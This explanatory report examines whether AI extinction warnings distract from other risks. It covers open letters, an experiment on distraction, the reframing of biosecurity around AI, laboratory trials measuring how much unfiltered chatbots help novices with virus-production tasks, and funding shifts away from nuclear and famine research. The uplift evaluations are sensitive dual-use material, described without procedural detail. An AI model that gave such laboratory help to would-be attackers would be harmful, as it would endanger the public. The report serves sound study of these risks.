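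By contrast, the March 2023 letter called for a pause that companies could refuse, and no leading company paused. The letter came out about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate away all jobs, and develop minds that might one day replace humans, combining present harms with distant ones. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, though the organizers had to remove some fake names from the early list. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors, whose work the letter had cited, replied that it dwelt on imaginary risks and ignored people whom AI was already harming. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that a pause was not nearly enough.

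Two of its signatories, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Cambridge center and Rachel Bronson of the Bulletin, came from broad-mandate organizations. Bronson signed two months after announcing a Clock setting mostly about Ukraine. The 2024 Clock statement, also issued under her presidency, still expressed skepticism that AI could be an existential threat by itself. A signature is therefore weak evidence that the signatory's organization has changed its priorities.

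The statement of May 2023 is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks on that scale such as pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison presents AI as a danger as serious as two that are already widely accepted. The statement doesn't rank the three or say what anyone should do, so a person who considered nuclear war far more urgent could sign in good conscience. This vagueness helped to get signatures from both the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and some of their critics, which was the main reason it made news. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the question of AI and extinction soon reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament, where the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the sentence that September.

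In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had earlier called for a pause, called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The statement's short preamble mentions lost jobs, lost freedoms and national security as well as extinction, which may explain why its signatories were unusually varied, from Steve Bannon on the American right to Prince Harry and Meghan. Much of the coverage was about the signatories. The statement covers only superintelligence, so someone could sign it and still oppose the 2026 calls to slow AI development in general.

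The institute has also campaigned on other risks. In 2017 it gathered more than 3,000 scientists' signatures for the United Nations talks on banning nuclear weapons. In February 2024 it joined The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior figures, in a letter asking world leaders to act on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI together. Both had eminent signatories, but neither became nearly as famous as the AI letters. The institute chose to write about AI more often, and journalists gave the AI letters far more coverage than the others.

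### Does talk of AI extinction distract?

Critics usually object that messaging about existential risk distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination against job applicants and the spread of fake images. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* told its readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee did not rule out a catastrophe. But according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse material.

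A different version of the charge matters more for the broad-mandate centers. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Washington Post* article from the same summer in which critics complain that students at elite universities obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". In this version, AI extinction competes for attention with nuclear war and pandemics rather than with biased software, so evidence on one version does not necessarily apply to the other.

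Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, explain how concern about extinction is supposed to distract from AI's present harms. Longtermists, they say, count so many future people that even a 1 percent chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive now. Companies also have reason to prefer the subject, because a distant catastrophe doesn't threaten their current products or profits. As evidence that resources have followed, they cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety research. The sum shows what the funder cared about, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to fighting discrimination by algorithms. Given that funder's other interests, pandemics or malaria seem likelier.

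*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) evaluates the charge that extinction talk distracts from present harms by considering, for each supposed effect of the talk, whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from those harms. One such claim is that warnings of doom attract investment by making AI look powerful. Investment did rise along with the warnings, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. More investment also need not mean less attention to present harms, since companies worry about scandals that damage their brands.

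The best experimental test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Depending on their group, participants saw either no headlines or five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely this was, and how much it would matter.

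| Effect of the existential-risk headlines on ratings | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

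If the headlines distracted people, the figures in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance, so they adjusted for this. After the adjustment, both figures in the first row and the +0.18 in the second remain significant. The −0.42 narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third study. The effect is worth testing again, but it is weak evidence that the headlines distracted people. In the third study, people in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

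The headlines made people more worried about extinction and no less worried about bias or lost jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes this as grounds to presume that any such claim of distraction is false. That goes too far, because the participants read only a handful of headlines in one sitting, not years of news coverage, and did not have to divide a budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result counts against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, where one subject can displace another.

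The published comparison also didn't cover other catastrophes. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how important they found other societal issues, but the article's main text gives no result for that question. The Bulletin therefore can't learn from the experiment whether warnings about AI make people care less about nuclear war or the climate.

Some psychologists have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear pushes out an old one. The COVID-19 pandemic provided a natural test. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British residents in 2019 and again in June 2020, and found no general decline in concern about climate change. Sisco and colleagues looked at several countries and also found that worry about the pandemic did not reduce worry about the climate, though the pandemic did take attention away from it. Newspapers and parliaments can cover only so many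 subjects at a time. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent study for AI and nuclear war, though it would be easy to show people the same AI headlines and ask them about both dangers.

Messages about extinction may not hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and two colleagues (2025) argue that such messages have not led to sustained public pressure on governments, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot connect the end of humanity to their own lives. They find that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. All four work for groups that run or study campaigns, so they have a professional interest in the answer. If they are right, the AI letters mattered less for their effect on public opinion than for their effect on the ministers, officials and donors who read them. These people also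 decide how much nuclear and biological work gets funded, and surveys of the general public cannot show whether the letters changed their minds.

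## How biosecurity programs were reframed around AI

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 named pandemics as a danger on the same scale as AI. Biosecurity specialists, who try to prevent dangerous outbreaks and limit the harm from those that occur, now often discuss AI. Many call the subject AIxBio, or AI-bio convergence, meaning the use of AI in the life sciences and its effects on biological threats and the defenses against them. Most of the defenses they recommend predate their interest in AI.

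### The agenda before AI

Biosecurity groups have long worked on some mix of the following:

- Surveillance, such as testing wastewater for the genetic material of a pathogen that has begun to spread.
- Laboratory safety, so that researchers don't infect themselves or let a pathogen escape.
- DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check the sequence and the customer before they ship it.
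- Respirators and other protective equipment for essential workers.
- Far-UVC, a band of ultraviolet light that can disinfect the air while people are in the room.
- Vaccines, antiviral drugs and rapid tests.

Twenty-four biosecurity grants that Open Philanthropy made between about 2023 and 2025 closely follow this agenda. They total roughly $32 million and paid for a far-UVC study at the University of Pretoria, drugs against influenza and henipaviruses, open-access articles on biosafety, and a retreat on the Biological Weapons Convention. None of the grant titles mentions AI, but several grants were for general support, which recipients can spend on AI. Open Philanthropy may also have classified some grants for work on AI and biology as AI grants.

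### Chatbots and design tools

Two worries brought AI into biosecurity work. One is that a chatbot could help a novice do laboratory work that normally requires years of training, by explaining each step and suggesting what went wrong. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

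The other worry is that biological design tools, AI models trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, could help an expert make something new. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that in August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said such models had helped them compose complete, working genomes for 16 viruses that infect only bacteria.

The two kinds of tool are also starting to merge. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how chatbots that write and run software can operate design tools for people who couldn't use them alone. However, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has yet started a biological weapons project by itself.

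### Four organizations before and after

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, has a biosecurity program alongside its nuclear work. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is a university center, SecureBio is a research nonprofit, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a British think tank that also works on AI.

| Organization | Typical earlier work | Work in 2025 and 2026 |
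|---|---|---|
| NTI | An index of 195 countries' readiness for epidemics | A forum and regular trend reports on AIxBio |
| Johns Hopkins center | A 2019 exercise about an imaginary coronavirus pandemic | A paper on which abilities of biological AI models are most worrying |
| SecureBio | Early detection of new pathogens from genetic sequences | Tests of AI models' biological abilities, and studies of how much they help novices |
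| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | A 2021 report on biosecurity, AI and government risk management | The same three subjects |

SecureBio changed most visibly. Its grants on the Open Philanthropy list include $3,430,000 for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for unfamiliar pathogens, and $570,000 for an early-warning project. By 2026 it was also publishing a stream of essays under the heading AIxBio. One of them, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, 2026), argues that governments shouldn't count on a lack of laboratory experience to stop an attacker. The AIxBio work is new research with new methods, not just a change of label, but there is no sign that SecureBio gave up detection to do it.

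NTI has added AI as a named subject. Its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) covers questions absent from its index, such as whether a shortage of biological data will widen the gap between open and proprietary models. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience hardly counts as a case of reframing, since it covered AI and biology together before ChatGPT existed. Open Philanthropy nevertheless listed $5,119,246 in general support for the Centre under biosecurity. The only Johns Hopkins grant on the same list is $86,981 for a scholars program, far too little to indicate what the Johns Hopkins center as a whole was doing.

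*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) includes all four organizations in a long list, drawn from a review of the research, of groups that do or fund work on AI and biosecurity. The list shows how widely the subject has spread. It is poor evidence that any one group changed course, since it also includes the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members were screening DNA orders more than a decade before ChatGPT.

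Some people who worked on biosecurity have also moved toward AI. Steph Guerra, a biologist, turned to biosecurity because of COVID-19, later built up the US government's capacity to test AI models for security risks, and now works on RAND's AI and biology team, according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). A count of staff by main subject would be much better evidence than individual careers, but none of the four organizations seems to have published one.

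### One urgent push, or two?

Coefficient Giving's 2026 post about scaling up names both AI and biosecurity in its title, but the text is mostly about AI. Every grant it describes in any detail is for AI safety or for tracking AI progress. For biosecurity, it gives spending totals but no examples of what the money funded. Readers could easily conclude that biosecurity had become a branch of AI safety.

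The funder's *Request for Proposals* for biosecurity, which closed in May 2026, gives a different impression of how much the program focuses on AI. It lists 28 hypothetical projects that the team would like to fund.

| Category | Example projects | Mention AI | Mention mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air and protective equipment | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Technical safeguards | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Policy and advocacy | 10 | 1 | 3 |
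| Training and building the field | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 28 | 8 | 4 |

AI dominates one category and is nearly absent from the others. The examples include air filters made from household textiles and stockpiles of reusable respirators, which someone could have proposed in 2015. The examples are not a list of grants, so the money may be divided differently.

The call does narrow the older agenda. The team places far-UVC, rapid diagnostics, broad-spectrum treatments and detecting pathogens by sequencing outside its core priorities, and warns that proposals in these areas are much less likely to succeed. Respirators and air cleaning remained core priorities, so AI research did not simply replace the older work. The team seems to favor equipment that people could use quickly against almost any pathogen, including one with no vaccine yet.

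### What the trials found

The argument for focusing on AI depends partly on uplift, the extra help that AI gives someone compared with the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test of uplift. All 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and could use the internet, and 77 could also use AI models. Participants worked alone on tasks modeled on producing a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

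The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance, but so few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a sizable benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

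They therefore combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. The analysis suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, but it may not have helped at all, and a large effect is unlikely. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. Participants in both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

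The trial covers one kind of user and one generation of models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. Its funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. Each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorized publication, but the funders had no authority over the design. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and took a team of four more than a year to plan and run. Four new frontier models came out while it was running.

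Other studies give a mixed picture that becomes clearer once one separates work on a computer from work at a bench. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice's help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gathers several earlier trials, including some by Anthropic. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

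| Trial | Participants | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Mixed weapons topics | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Separate pilot, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory | AI group did better, but too few people to tell |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory | No significant uplift on the main measure |

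The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more worried. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, and that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Neither result contradicts Hong and colleagues, because the first concerns writing a plan and the second lacks a comparison with novices working without AI.

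A reanalysis published in November 2026 gives more reason to expect a different result from newer models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a review of the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task. The original coding suggested that 56 people had planned the task correctly but only 12 of them (about 21 percent) succeeded, which pointed to poor laboratory technique. In fact, only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate among them was 41 percent. Many of the others had received wrong advice from the AI, including errors that 2026 models no longer make. The people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory, so the 41 percent doesn't show how the rest would have done with better advice.

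Nobody has yet published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans and an expert graded them. Reflection gave the control group an existing model, Kimi K3, to measure what releasing its own model would add. The result was not statistically significant, and Reflection's laboratory trials were still at an early stage.

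### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies have not waited for such trials. In July 2025, while Hong's participants were still in the laboratory, OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability as a precaution. OpenAI's own rules require extra safeguards at that level. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

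Anthropic went further in one respect in June 2026, stating in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The trial tested undergraduates, so its weak result for novices gives little reassurance about skilled, well-funded teams. Writing for METR, one of the trial's co-authors urges researchers to start designing trials with experts now, even though experts are harder to recruit and their success is harder to define.

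These decisions are evidence of what the companies believe, and the companies have information that outsiders lack. They also choose the thresholds and judge whether they have crossed them. A company may sensibly set a cautious threshold because extra safeguards are less harmful than a disaster, but this makes reaching the threshold a poor substitute for a measured increase in risk.

### Has the threat changed, or the label?

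The reframing has three plausible explanations. AI may have changed the threat. Groups may describe old work in terms of AI because that attracts funding. Or they may sincerely offer AI as a new reason to build defenses they already wanted. More than one explanation can apply to the same organization.

If the threat has changed, better trials should find larger uplift as models improve, and specialists should revise their views when a result surprises them. Parry, Williams and colleagues tested the second prediction in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before the trial's results came out, they surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Virologists were furthest off, at 40 percent.

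The respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Among those who answered both surveys, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after they saw the results. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, they raised the figure to 0.7 percent. They were therefore willing to revise their estimates in either direction, but a weak result did not persuade them that the danger was small. Much of their estimate evidently rests on other things, including laboratory accidents, which the question also covered.

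Detecting relabeling would require comparing the same group's projects, methods and budgets before and after AI appeared in its titles, and nobody seems to have done this. Groups have an incentive to relabel. The AI Safety Fund (AISF), for example, has offered grants of $350,000 to $600,000 for technical projects on AI safety in biology and cybersecurity, which would exclude work such as respirator design. But the 24 older grants show that groups could raise large sums for biosecurity without mentioning AI, even from a funder that cared a great deal about AI.

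Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to pursue old biosecurity aims, so its name is not just a label. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, a repost of the government's announcement, lists the lab's first tasks as detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments. Much of its support also ties it to AI. The government is providing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million, largely as computing power, model access and credits, which can't be used to buy equipment such as respirators. A separate government competition in 2026, *Biosecurity Frontiers*, covers surveillance and protective equipment as well as AI, but offers at most £2 million.

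The best evidence that AI has become a new reason for old defenses is Coefficient Giving's call for proposals, which begins with AI but is mainly for projects that don't involve it. The same funder supported a Renaissance Philanthropy program on cleaner air, DNA screening and outbreak detection. Renaissance Philanthropy cites a count of fewer than 200 people worldwide working full-time on catastrophic risks from engineered pathogens. In a field that small, donors drawn by AI could easily increase the older work too.

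### Natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents

Some of the older agenda could still be neglected. Natural outbreaks have killed far more people than biological weapons, and laboratory leaks are not uncommon, according to a *BMJ* history listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Yet Coefficient Giving's call is about engineered threats and doesn't include laboratory safety in its categories or examples.

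The usual reply is that most defenses work whatever the source of an outbreak. This is true of some defenses and false of others.

| Measure | Natural outbreak | Laboratory accident | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators and clean air | Limits spread | Limits spread | Limits spread |
| Surveillance | Earlier warning | Earlier warning | Earlier warning |
| Vaccines and treatments | Fewer deaths | Fewer deaths | Fewer deaths, if they work on the pathogen |
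| Laboratory safety | Little effect | Prevents it | Little effect |
| DNA synthesis screening | No effect | Little effect | Makes it harder |
| Safeguards on AI models | No effect | Little effect | Makes it harder |

The reply is convincing for a program that buys respirators but much less convincing for one that tests chatbots. Public health agencies also spend far more on natural disease than these organizations could, so a small nonprofit may do little harm by leaving influenza drugs to them. That reasoning applies less to laboratory safety, because fewer organizations have an obvious reason to fund it.

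AI is only one reason for this focus on engineered pathogens. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from natural pandemics this century at about one in 10,000, roughly 300 times lower than his estimate for engineered ones. People who accept those estimates would have prioritized engineered threats even without advances in AI.

### Mirror life

One of the most alarming biological warnings of recent years, about mirror bacteria, had little to do with AI. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed or right-handed forms, and all known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made any, but in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that they could be uniquely dangerous. Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect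 mirror bacteria. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. If so, mirror bacteria could spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and crops.

The scientists, some of whom had wanted to create mirror cells themselves, thought that creating them was at least ten years away. They recommended that nobody try unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe. Their argument rests on immunology and ecology, so a team that only tested chatbots would have struggled to make it. AI might make mirror cells possible sooner by speeding up research in general, but the danger doesn't depend on that.

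Mirror life has since attracted money alongside AI. Coefficient Giving supports the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which brings scientists together to decide how to respond. Coefficient Giving also funds respirators and air cleaning, and one reason it gives is that some pathogens could persist everywhere in the environment, so people would need protection for far longer than a single wave of disease.

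## Whether AI crowds out work on nuclear war and food security

Biosecurity groups found new donors as interest in AI grew. Nuclear groups, and the few people who study how to feed the world after a disaster, lost money in the same period, and some of them blame AI. The timing of the largest loss in the nuclear field and the donor's stated reasons suggest a different cause. AI is a much more plausible cause of the cuts to food research.

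### What would show crowding out

To show that AI crowds out work on nuclear war or food security, one has to find a fall in the amount of that work, trace it to money or people that moved to AI, and have some reason to think they would otherwise have stayed. A falling share isn't enough, because nuclear work can lose share to AI even if its own funding doesn't fall.

Budgets also shrink for reasons unrelated to AI. A foundation may close a program that disappointed it, or decide that malaria is more urgent. These cuts hurt grantees just as much, but they would have happened even if funders had been less enthusiastic about AI.

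Any claim about what a donor would otherwise have done is partly a guess, but it helps to know when the donor made its decision and whether its total giving also fell.

### The MacArthur Foundation leaves the nuclear field

The MacArthur Foundation in Chicago was one of the largest private funders of nuclear security. According to its *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation gave $460 million over three decades and another $100 million between 2015 and 2020. It decided to stop at the end of 2020, as its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* recounts, and announced the decision in February 2021. A final $30 million, spread over three years, made the exit less abrupt.

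In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who managed MacArthur's nuclear program, explained that they saw no "line of sight" to their goals in the time available. The program was one of the foundation's "big bets", large efforts with a fixed end and a midpoint review. MacArthur based its decision to end the program on that review, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. The foundation did not single out nuclear weapons, since it was also ending three other programs within a few years, as Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* describes.

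None of these explanations involves AI, and the decision came almost two years before ChatGPT's release. In its final nuclear grants, MacArthur tried to connect nuclear weapons with climate change, not AI. Its public reasons may be incomplete, and it had a fairly new president who was reviewing its priorities. MacArthur has since taken up AI, joining a group of foundations that pledged $500 million in October 2025, about two years after it left the nuclear field. AI may help explain why MacArthur hasn't returned to that field, but there is no good evidence that it left because of AI.

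How much the field lost depends on the starting year. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* gives these yearly totals, which it credits to a database called the Peace and Security Funding Map:

| Year | Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
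| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

The 2021 total is about two-fifths below the 2016 total and two-thirds below the 2018 total. Most of the drop came before MacArthur's announcement. Some of it may be due to bookkeeping, since a few large multi-year grants can inflate the total for the year donors award them.

Estimates of the funding lost through MacArthur's exit also differ. *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* reports a drop of $20 million a year, from $50 million to $30 million. Toma (2022) expected a gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023. The larger figure is close to what MacArthur used to give, while Toma's accounts for new funders who were already arriving.

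Even the smaller gap was serious for groups with few other donors. John Tierney, who directs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wrote that his organization would lose its largest grant, worth $335,000 a year. Governments spend far more than foundations on nuclear security, but they are unlikely to pay outsiders to criticize their weapons policy.

### Who stepped in

Some of the new money came from donors close to effective altruism, the same movement that favored AI. Carl Robichaud led nuclear grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation of New York for more than a decade. He now runs the nuclear program at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, according to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. In April 2022, while MacArthur was leaving the field, Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 over two years to support his grantmaking, according to its *Longview Philanthropy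 — Nuclear Security Grantmaking*. Open Philanthropy was by then a major funder of AI safety.

In 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York announced a consortium to reduce nuclear dangers. Its first partners were Longview, the donor PAX sapiens, and Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity. Carnegie says the Global Challenges Foundation in Sweden joined later.

The consortium's first round drew nearly 500 applications. Longview counted more than $68 million in promising proposals, of which the consortium funded $5.4 million, or about 8 percent. The nuclear field evidently has more promising projects than money to fund them. Coefficient Giving could have paid for all the rest with less than a fifth of what it spent on technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. It missed an opportunity to do so, but it did not divert that money from the nuclear field, because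 the money had never been there.

AI is also only one part of these donors' nuclear agenda. The Carnegie Corporation of New York announced grants to twenty organizations, eight of them chosen through the consortium. The grants' subjects included research on how AI and space affect nuclear risk, training for young specialists, and simulations of how to calm a crisis.

The Future of Life Institute has published letters about AI, but in 2023 it also funded studies of how a nuclear war would affect the climate and food supplies. Arms control groups rarely fund such work because they aim to prevent nuclear war.

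### What a nuclear war would do to food

The best-known estimate of famine after a nuclear war comes from Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*. They considered six possible wars, each lifting a different amount of soot into the stratosphere, and used a climate model to calculate the resulting changes in temperature, rain and sunlight. They put these changes into models of fisheries and four major crops, then estimated how many calories each country would have once its stored food was gone, assuming that international trade had stopped.

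| War | Soot, in millions of tonnes | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 larger weapons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India and Pakistan, 500 still larger weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

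In each case, famine threatens far more people than the explosions kill, and most of those at risk live in countries that no bomb has hit. Wasting less food would help only a little.

The weakest step in the argument is the estimate of how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would get there than the argument assumes. ALLFED, which has an interest in taking the danger seriously, also expects less than the worst case. In late 2024, its median estimate for a full-scale war between NATO and Russia was about 40 million tonnes of soot, enough to cut crop yields by about 45 percent. A year later, it had lowered this to about 30 million tonnes and 35 percent, but it now expected more damage to industry, and losing supplies such as fertilizer would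 cut yields by roughly another 20 percent.

ALLFED studies how people could feed themselves in a nuclear winter. They could eat the grain that now goes to animals and biofuel, move hardy crops to places that are still warm enough, build cheap greenhouses, farm seaweed, and convert paper mills to make sugar from plant fiber. Most of these measures would help equally after a huge volcanic eruption. ALLFED thinks the technology could feed everyone even in some of the most extreme scenarios, but that policy and economic plans are still missing. The technology also needs to be tested. Growing crops in a chamber that imitates nuclear winter would cost about $100,000, and a field trial would cost $200,000 to $600,000.

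### ALLFED loses its main donor

ALLFED got most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given it nearly $1.3 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum. The later amounts come from the fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and the equivalent page for 2025. The 2023 total is the sum of the listed grants.

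| Round | All recommended grants | To ALLFED | ALLFED's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $20.5 million | $1,159,000 | 5.6% |
| 2024 | $19.0 million | $113,000 | 0.6% |
| 2025 | $34.3 million | $40,000 | 0.1% |

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund actually recommended only $30,000, but ALLFED had already received $40,000 as an advance.

ALLFED's public appeals follow the same course. ALLFED (2023) asked for money to expand, including $500,000 for about five more positions, and did not suggest a crisis. In late 2024 it reported that the fund had given it about one-eighth of the average for the previous three years, which implies an average of roughly $900,000. A few months later, in *ALLFED emergency appeal*, Denkenberger (2025) asked for $800,000 and warned that without it the organization he co-founded would cut half its budget and reduce its team in June. If the $800,000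 was meant to replace the missing half, the full budget was about $1.6 million a year.

By November 2025 ALLFED had halved its programs and its team. It wanted $400,000 beyond what it expected from major funders to keep its core staff and main projects going for a year. It still released 16 papers in 2025, as many as it had submitted in 2024. Research takes time to appear in print, so its publication count did not yet reflect the cut.

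### Did AI take the money?

Denkenberger attributes the loss to a shift in the fund's priorities toward AI safety. He was a disappointed applicant, but the figures support his account. ALLFED's funding fell by 97 percent between the first half of 2023 and 2025, while the fund's recommendations grew and AI came to dominate them. ALLFED would have had about $1.1 million more in 2025 if it had received the same amount as in 2023, and $1.9 million more if it had kept the same share. The lower figure is probably fairer, since the 2025 round went far over its planned $10 million to $20 million, possibly because of worry about AI.

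Other changes could explain part of the fall. The 2023 round distributed money from two funders, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, but Tallinn was the only funder in 2024 and 2025. The 2023 announcement doesn't show which of them paid for ALLFED. The evaluators also changed. The fund designed its process to favor projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, so a project can lose a lot of money if it loses a single enthusiast. The main panel's evaluators recommended nothing for ALLFED in either 2024 or 2025.

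They may also have doubted that the work was good value. Outside assessments, which ALLFED lists, vary widely. The charity evaluator CEARCH judged that campaigning for governments to prepare for nuclear and volcanic winters could do around 30 times as much good per dollar as a typical charity recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to save lives. Nuño Sempere, a researcher who reviewed several longtermist organizations, strongly disagreed with ALLFED's own estimates but found the case for an organization in this area fairly solid. Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities guessed that a project to show how food production could expand quickly would cost $260 million for each 0.01 percentage point of existential risk it removed, with a 70 percent range of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. That range is wide enough that a donor could reasonably rank food research near the top or bottom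 of their list.

The fund still supports some work outside AI. Its recommendations for SecureBio and SecureDNA, a related DNA screening project, rose from $382,000 in 2024 to $2.25 million in 2025. ALLFED argues that most funders of catastrophic-risk work now concentrate on AI and on biological threats that AI makes worse, leaving little for work on what people would do if prevention failed. It also blames a cause other than AI, donors' efforts to fill the gap in global health left by USAID, the American aid agency.

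Open Philanthropy, by contrast, never funded ALLFED, so there was no drop in its support to explain. Several of its teams discussed ALLFED's appeal and concluded that there was no fit, and Denkenberger says they never gave a direct reason. Open Philanthropy did help pay for the famine research by Xia and colleagues, but ALLFED reports that by late 2025 the funder no longer described nuclear war or general resilience as priorities. This could also be crowding out, but it's hard to tell without knowing why the funder lost interest.

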